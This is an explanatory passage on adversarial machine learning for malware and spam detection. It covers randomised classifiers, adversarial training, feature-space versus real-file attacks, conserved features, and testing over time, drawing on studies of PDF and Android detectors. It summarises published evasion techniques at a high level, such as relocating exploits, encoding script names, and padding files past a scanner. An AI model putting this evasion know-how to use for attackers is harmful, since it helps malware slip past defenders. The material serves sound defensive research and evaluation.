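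However, they prove that with two labels, some fixed classifier does at least as well as the mixture. It flags an input when the mixture's probability of flagging exceeds a suitable threshold. For an even mixture of two classifiers, this means flagging either when at least one of them does or only when both do. The mixture's error under attack is the average of these two rules' errors, so at least one rule must do as well as the mixture. The fixed classifier may be nonlinear even if both members of the mixture are linear, which is how a mixture can beat every linear classifier without beating every fixed one.

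In the detector example, flagging a file when either detector flags it would catch at least 90% of attack A and 80% of attack B. But it would also include the false alarms from both detectors and require the defender to run both on every file. Randomising still makes sense if the defender has time to run only one detector per file.

This result is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem because the attackers differ. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' attacker faces no penalty for his changes. Randomising can discourage an attacker who does face one in a way that a fixed rule can't, because he may give up when his chance of success falls, as the spammer did when the defender announced the probabilities.

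Whether randomising helps also depends on how the defender measures loss. With linear scores, the hinge loss and a worst-case attacker, randomising over filters never helps, because a single filter with their average weights has a loss no higher than their average loss on every input. Randomising can help only when the defender counts errors or uses another loss that isn't convex in the weights.

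With more than two labels, randomising can help even if the defender can use any classifier. Suppose that three equally common images belong to three different classes, and each pair can be altered into the same ambiguous image. An original is safe only if both of the ambiguous images it can become are given its label, so a fixed classifier can protect at most one original and has an error under attack of at least 2/3. If the classifier instead picks evenly between the two possible labels for each ambiguous image, the error under attack is 1/2 for every original. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study when randomising helps in this way. This could matter for a system that sorts malware into families, but not for one that only separates malicious files from benign ones.

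Many other defences add random noise to the input or inside the network instead of choosing at random among a few networks. An attacker can counter this by averaging over many draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation. In tests reported in *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of draws per attack step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised defence's accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At the largest budget, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, so a test with 10 would have overstated the defence's robustness.

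*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested attackers who see only a network's output scores and average up to ten queries at each step. These attackers succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random number, still lowered their success rate by at least about 45%. That result covers one network and one attack algorithm, and the record of earlier random defences is a reason for caution. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) report that one such defence won a competition in 2017 but was later broken, and that another was broken three years after its publication.

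### Repeated attempts, equal treatment and audit

A spammer who sends a million emails cares about the share that gets through, so the average catch rate is a good measure of his prospects. But an intruder may need only one success. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove theorems about average error. They point out that other researchers have studied attackers who get several independent attempts and can therefore exploit any uncertainty in the classifier's answer.

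Drawing a detector once for each sender, instead of afresh for each attempt, doesn't necessarily help the defender. In the detector example, suppose the chosen detector catches each attempt independently. An attacker who tries A twice and B once gets at least one through with probability 89% if the draw is fixed, compared with 83% if it is fresh, because each detector is weak against one of his attacks. The defender could instead compute the draw from the file and a secret key, so that sending an identical file again gives the same answer, but an attacker can avoid this by changing one irrelevant byte. Closing an account after its first detected attack is more effective if new accounts are expensive, because it leaves the attacker with one attempt and a 45% chance of success.

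Randomising also treats identical cases differently. If two customers send the same honest message, one copy may be delivered and the other blocked. The defender can't use the message alone to explain the decision to a customer who complains. An auditor who reruns the message may get a different answer, so the defender has to record which classifier made each decision, or the random number behind it. That record has to stay secret from attackers for as long as it could help them predict later draws.

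*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs, while keeping their performance. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) uses randomness only in training, when lowering a graphics processor's voltage causes small random errors. Under both approaches, the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, but neither helps a defender who relies on the attacker not knowing which files staff will inspect.

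## Testing whether the defence holds

A trained defence comes with a number, such as an adversarial loss or a guaranteed catch rate. That number is only as reliable as the attack routine and the model of the attacker behind it, so the defender has to test both. Starting with attacks on real files makes a failure hard to interpret, because the cause could be a badly set threshold, unfinished training or a wrong model. It is easier to find the fault by testing in this order:

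| Test | Sign of failure | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate | The rate is higher on a fresh set of benign inputs | Too few benign inputs, or unrepresentative ones |
| 2. Measure detection without an attack | Detection is well below an ordinary classifier's | The modelled attacker is too strong |
| 3. Repeat the training attack on new originals | Many attacks succeed | Training stopped too early or used too few originals |
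| 4. Use stronger searches and other kinds of change | Attacks succeed | The routine was too weak if training allowed these changes; otherwise the attacker model is too narrow |
| 5. Alter real files or emails | Working attacks get through, although attacks on the features fail | The model omits a real change, or the software that computes the features is easy to fool |
| 6. Repeat the tests on later data | Detection falls or false alarms rise | Drift, or attackers who have adapted |

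### Holding false alarms fixed

A classifier can look robust merely because it flags more inputs. The disguised prize email scored −0.3 under the original five-word filter. Adding 0.4 to every score would flag it without adversarial training, but would also flag every legitimate email that previously scored between −0.4 and 0. A comparison of two classifiers is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate, the share of benign inputs they flag.

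*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors. A detector must flag at most 1% of benign apps in a held-out set before the organisers test its robustness. They then measure how much malware it detects after an attacker has changed 0, 25, 50 and 100 features, and the result at 100 decides the winner. In a separate track, the attacks modify the apps themselves.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If 100 out of 100,000 files are malicious, that rate produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a rate of 0.07% for an ordinary neural network and 0.56% for the main hardened one, or about 70 and 560 false alarms in those 100,000 files. It also cites two earlier attempts at adversarial retraining that raised the rate to as high as 85% for PDF files and 67%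 for Android apps.

Measuring such low rates takes many benign files. Chen and colleagues tested on 2,698, so the 0.07% corresponds to just two of them.

Hardening a classifier can damage ordinary detection in ways that a summary over all thresholds doesn't show. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) retrained a PDF malware detector. The area under its ROC curve, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, stayed above 99%. But detection fell significantly at false-alarm rates below 1%, where a defender would run the detector.

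### Repeating the training attack

The next test is to run the attack used in training on originals that the classifier has never seen. Tong and colleagues did this with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF file. It keeps the most promising variants and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that they still behave maliciously.

Researchers retrained one detector on attacks that the program EvadeML made from 40 malicious files. EvadeML began to fail noticeably only after six rounds of retraining, and after ten it could no longer get any of the 40 files past the detector. It also failed on 96 of 100 new files. A defender who had stopped after two or three rounds would have seen many more successful attacks.

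If attacks fail on the originals used in training but succeed on new ones, the defender probably trained on too few originals. If attacks succeed on both, either training stopped too early or this type of classifier can't do better.

### An exact solver against PDF detectors

Chen and colleagues' results show how much a classifier's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, images and scripts. The classifiers use 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the file has an object at a particular place in the tree.

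The usual measure of distance counts the features that changed, which is a poor measure of effort. Pasting in pages from a benign document is a single edit that can switch on up to 1,195 features. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced the subtree distance, which counts the branches directly under the root that differ between two files. All pages belong to one branch, so adding any number of them gives a distance of 1. The largest possible distance is 42.

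They trained a neural network to withstand any insertion within one branch and any deletion within one branch. They added an upper bound on the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss, and computed that bound from the range of outputs the network could produce. They could prove that the network withstood every deletion in one branch for 99.7% of malicious test files, every insertion in one branch for 91.9%, and every deletion in two branches for 85.3%. They could prove nothing about insertions in 41 or 42 branches.

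The classifiers trained for comparison were monotonic, meaning ensembles of trees in which adding a feature can never make a file look more benign. An attacker can't evade them by only adding features, so he has to delete some. The exact MILP attack on trees evaded all four monotonic classifiers for all 3,416 malicious files, with at most 15 feature changes per file. The weakest classifier had ten trees, and two deletions were enough to evade it for 10% of files, while six changes were enough for all of them.

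The hardened network caught 10.5% of the files when the attacker could change up to 15 features, and 7.4% when the attacker could change any number. An ordinary network caught none once the attacker could change 19.

However, the networks faced a gradient attack instead of the exact solver, so the hardened network's lead over the monotonic classifiers may partly reflect a weaker attack. The gradient search ran for 200,000 steps but made no progress against the hardened network after the first 60, so it may have got stuck and missed better attacks.

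Another of their results shows how to recognise a weak search. They ran a gradient attack on a conventionally retrained network, allowing insertions in one branch, 41 branches and all 42. The attack evaded the network for 15.4%, 12.7% and 5.3% of files respectively. Giving an attacker more options can't make the best attack worse, since the attacker could still use the one-branch attacks that worked. The success rate therefore fell because the search was faulty, and the 5.3% greatly understates the danger.

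### Hardening that moves the weak spot

Training against one kind of change can make another kind more effective. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to withstand only insertions in one branch, it became much easier to evade by deletion.

| Training | Withstands any deletion in one branch: proven | Not evaded by a gradient attack with such deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.3% | 98.5% |
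| insertions only | 46.4% | 50.1% |
| insertions and deletions | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The true share of files that withstand every such deletion lies between the two figures in each row. The ranges for the first two rows don't overlap, so the network did become weaker, and a loose proof or a poor attack can't alone explain the drop.

Kantchelian and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2016 experiments on handwritten digits. They hardened an ensemble of trees against attacks that changed at most 28 pixels by any amount. The hardened ensemble was the hardest of their classifiers to evade when they measured attacks by the number of pixels changed. By their other three measures, including straight-line distance, it was easier to evade than the original ensemble.

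A defender can avoid some of this by training against the changes that are easiest for the attacker to make. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that buying new domain names costs a spammer less than renting new servers. A change can also be easier to make in one direction than in the other. Removing a digital signature from a program, for example, is easier than getting Microsoft to sign it.

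The method assigns each feature a range within which the attacker can raise or lower it. When the training algorithm considers a question for a tree, it finds the examples that the attacker could move across the threshold and puts each one on whichever side makes the question less useful. It then picks the question that remains most useful.

Suppose two spam emails have 8 and 9 links and come from accounts that are 1 and 2 months old. Two honest emails have 5 and 6 links and come from accounts that are 3 and 5 months old. Flagging emails with more than 7 links separates the two groups perfectly. But links are easy to remove, and if the spammer can drop three from each email, both spam emails get through. If he can make an account look at most one month older, flagging emails from accounts under 4 months old still catches both. This rule wrongly flags one honest email, but the link rule would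 miss two spam emails, so the method uses age.

In a case study on Twitter spam, the best of 19 cost-aware models raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinarily trained model. The test attacker minimised costs based on the same ranges that the defender had used in training, so the result doesn't show what happens if the defender has misjudged those costs. The cost-aware models also became more robust under two standard measures of distance, which suggests the gain isn't limited to one definition of cost.

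One benchmark, which used the same algorithm without the costs, shows why testers have to check ordinary detection before robustness. Evading its random forest for detecting engine misfires took changes 3.9 times as large as evading an ordinary forest did. The forest was 92% accurate, but always predicting the more common class would have been right about 90% of the time. It was hard to evade largely because it rarely predicted the less common class.

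### When a change to features matches no file

All the attacks on PDF classifiers in the comparison with the solver changed features rather than files. Researchers call the set of possible feature values the feature space, and the set of real emails, files or programs the problem space. An attack in the feature space may describe something that can't exist. If a filter reads an email's length and checks it for "thanks", "meeting" and "invoice", an attack might mark all three words as present and cut the length to two words. Tong and colleagues give the example of a PDF file that gains an object, with no other change, but becomes smaller.

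Other changes are possible but useless to the attacker, such as deleting the script that carries out the attack. An attacker can also add many instructions that do nothing, which may alter a program's features considerably without changing its behaviour.

The defender also can't simply convert the feature values back into a file. "Are you free for a meeting?" and "For a meeting, are you free?" have the same word features, and those features leave out much of what makes an email readable. *REPLICANT* (2026) discusses this as the inverse mapping problem. Attacks on real programs avoid it by making only edits with a known effect on the features, such as transplanting pieces of code from harmless apps.

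Chen and colleagues measured how many feature attacks still work after conversion to PDF files. They took 495 malicious originals whose behaviour their sandbox could recognise and rebuilt the altered versions as PDFs. For each feature the attack had changed, they deleted the corresponding object or inserted a simple one from a benign file.

| Average share of attacks that succeed | 13 neural networks | 4 monotonic classifiers |
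|---|---|---|
| altered features evade the classifier | 99.4% | 100% |
| rebuilt PDF evades the classifier | 64.8% | 91.8% |
| rebuilt PDF evades it and is still malicious | 5.8% | 0% |

The solver had evaded the monotonic classifiers by deleting the exploit, the part of the file that does the damage. Chen and colleagues wrote another attack that instead moves the exploit elsewhere in the file before deleting other objects. It got every file past the monotonic classifier they tested, with at most ten feature changes, and the files stayed malicious.

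The hardened network took more work to evade. An evolutionary search like EvadeML eventually got working versions of all the files past it, but needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack, inserting malicious code into benign PDF files, and the hardened network missed all 250 of the resulting files. Its training had covered only edits to malicious files.

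Tests that use only feature attacks are still common. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses only these attacks, on the grounds that they allow controlled evaluation and are practically relevant. They make it easy to give every defence the same test, but a high score doesn't show whether working malware gets through.

### The case against training on feature attacks

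Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that feature attacks are also a poor basis for training. They tested Android malware detectors with about 75,000 benign and 5,700 malicious apps. Among these detectors, Drebin checks whether an app contains certain permissions, commands and other items, and MaMaDroid measures how often code in one part of an app calls code in another.

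They retrained each detector either on an attack that alters real apps or on one of two feature attacks. One feature attack was the search that changes one feature at a time, and the other added random noise. They used 40 malicious apps for retraining and 100 others for testing. These are the shares of altered apps that the detectors caught:

| Detector and attack on real apps | Ordinary training | Retrained on feature attacks | Retrained on the same real attack |
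|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, hides suspicious commands | 65% | 69–80% | 90% |
| Drebin, encrypts text in the code | 80% | 78–85% | 92% |
| Drebin, hides permission requests | 42% | 53–55% | 88% |
| Neural network with Drebin's features, hides permission requests | 61% | 50–62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, moves code at random | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid, moves code using statistics | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The paper's text and tables differ on some of these figures. For the neural network, a table implies 77% in the last column instead of 88%.

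Retraining on feature attacks never closed the gap in these six cases, and it could lower the neural network's detection by 11 points. Berger and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples can bias a classifier and make it worse at recognising real attacks.

The Android malware detector MaMaDroid illustrates what a feature attack can miss. Suppose half the calls from one part of an app go to part A and half to part B. If the attacker moves some code, the shares might become 10% and 90%. A feature attack that changes one number at a time might instead produce 10% and 50%, which no app could have because the shares must add up to 100%. Training on such examples didn't prepare the detector for attacks that change both shares together.

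The last column makes the alternative look better than it is, though. The attacks on real apps apply a prepared trick without consulting the classifier. One, for example, replaces every permission request with a differently named request that Drebin doesn't recognise. A detector retrained on this trick can learn to spot the trick itself, and is then tested on the same trick. Berger and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for comparison. The results don't show what would happen if the attacker studied the retrained detector and changed his method.

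### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues had already studied the same question for PDF files and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They agreed that training on ordinary feature attacks may not be enough, but found that a small constraint fixes much of the problem. They call a feature conserved if the attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. One example is the feature for a script that runs when the file opens. In a spam filter, a conserved feature might be the presence of a link that the spammer needs people to click.

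If S is the set of conserved features, the attack routine solves

minimise f(x′) + λ·‖x′ − xA‖² subject to x′ᵢ = xAᵢ for every i in S,

where λ sets the cost of changes. Apart from the constraint, this is the feature attack they used before, and the defender retrains on its results in the same way.

The tests covered four detectors. SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of a file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and details such as its size; one version represents these as numbers and the other as yes-or-no features. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

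| Detector | Ordinary training | Feature attacks | Feature attacks with conserved features | EvadeML attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The constraint closed most or all of the gap for detectors based on structure. It wasn't needed for detectors based on content, so the value of feature attacks depends heavily on which features the classifier uses. With only 100 test files, small differences mean little. A detector that catches 97% of attacks in the long run would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100.

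Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Ordinary statistical methods don't reliably identify them. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to use only the eight most useful features, just three of those were conserved. Many features that distinguish malware well, such as a missing author name, reflect only attackers' carelessness and are easy to change.

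Choosing the fixed features by hand can also go wrong. With only the JavaScript-related features fixed, as an expert might choose, SL2013 withstood EvadeML for all 100 files, but Hidost withstood it for only 53.

A defence that relies on conserved features has to be tested against attacks that hide those features from the classifier but keep their function. An Android app may need a permission to do harm, but the attack on permission requests in Berger and colleagues' study kept the permission while removing the feature. Tong and colleagues built a similar attack on PDFRate by writing names such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF readers decode but the detector didn't. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while the one that used all features, retrained with the conserved ones held fixed, caught 98%.

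### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

In Tong and colleagues' tests, the detectors retrained on EvadeML did well against it but often failed against other attacks. In most cases they caught nothing produced by MalGAN, a neural network that adds benign features to malware. The detectors retrained on feature attacks with conserved features caught everything MalGAN produced. MalGAN produced only feature vectors, but an attacker could probably build the actual files, because the attack only adds objects.

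An attack that inserts malicious code into benign files also defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML. The detectors with conserved features were more robust, though not immune. A likely reason for the difference is that EvadeML repeats certain kinds of edit, which a classifier can learn to recognise, while the feature attack covers many more combinations.

Berger and colleagues found that training on one real attack usually helped against others. Retraining Drebin on one of two attacks that hide permission requests raised detection of the other by 42 to 45 points. Retraining it on hidden commands, a different kind of attack, raised detection of both permission attacks by 24 to 33 points. Retraining it on encrypted text raised detection of one permission attack by 9 points but did not help against the other. But retraining the neural network on either hidden commands or encrypted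 text lowered detection of both permission attacks by 5 to 7 points.

A defender should therefore keep at least one kind of attack out of training and use it only for testing. The recent paper *REPLICANT* describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that have consistently proved robust in tests, but the attacks used in training still determine what a classifier learns to withstand.

### Testing on later data

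Randomly splitting one collection of files can put malware from the same campaigns in both the training and test sets. A fairer test uses only data from before a certain date to train the classifier and set its threshold, then measures detection on data from the following months.

Chen and colleagues' monotonic classifiers were about 99% accurate on their PDF collection, but in earlier work by Inigo Incer and others, a monotonic classifier tested over time on more than 1.1 million programs detected only 62% of malware. Requiring that added features never help the attacker had lowered that detection rate by 13%. The two studies used different kinds of file, so testing over time may not explain the whole difference.

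If detection falls on later data, the defender needs to know whether attackers are responding to the classifier. Rising false alarms suggest ordinary drift, because attackers don't change other people's legitimate files. If only detection falls, the defender can compare the deployed classifier with one trained at the same time but never deployed. Malware that has changed for unrelated reasons should reduce detection by both, whereas attackers studying the deployed classifier should reduce its detection more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because malware modified to evade one classifier often evades others.

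### What happens after deployment

Laboratory tests measure how well a classifier handles a given attack. They can't show how often attackers will use it, or whether they will find a better one or give up and look for an easier target. The choice of starting files also limits the results. Tong et al. and Chen et al. both drew on 500 malicious PDFs that earlier researchers had picked from 10,980 because a sandbox reliably recognised their behaviour, so results may differ for malware that hides from sandboxes. Chen et al.'s sandbox ran Windows XP and an old version of Adobe's PDF reader.

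Evidence from deployed systems covers only parts of the problem. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration in which lengthening a PDF file to about 7 million bytes got malware past Gmail's scanner. This confirms that such attacks worked outside the laboratory, but doesn't show whether they would work on the scanner today. Cisco Talos's monitoring up to 2025 shows that spammers hide text in real emails, but not how often this gets the emails past filters. Anthropic's trial of its newest classifiers on real traffic found that they rarely flagged an exchange. The flag rate puts an upper limit on false alarms but doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers missed.

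Missed attacks are hard to count because they look like ordinary traffic. An email provider can have people check a random sample of delivered mail. If they find 10 spam emails among 2,000, about 0.5% of delivered mail is spam. A steady rise in that share after a filter update suggests that spammers are adapting to it. Testing a new filter alongside the old one without letting it block mail is safer, but it can't show whether spammers will adapt, because they see only the old filter's decisions.

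Sampling works for spam because there is so much of it. But if one email in a million carries a targeted attack, a sample of 2,000 emails will almost certainly contain none.
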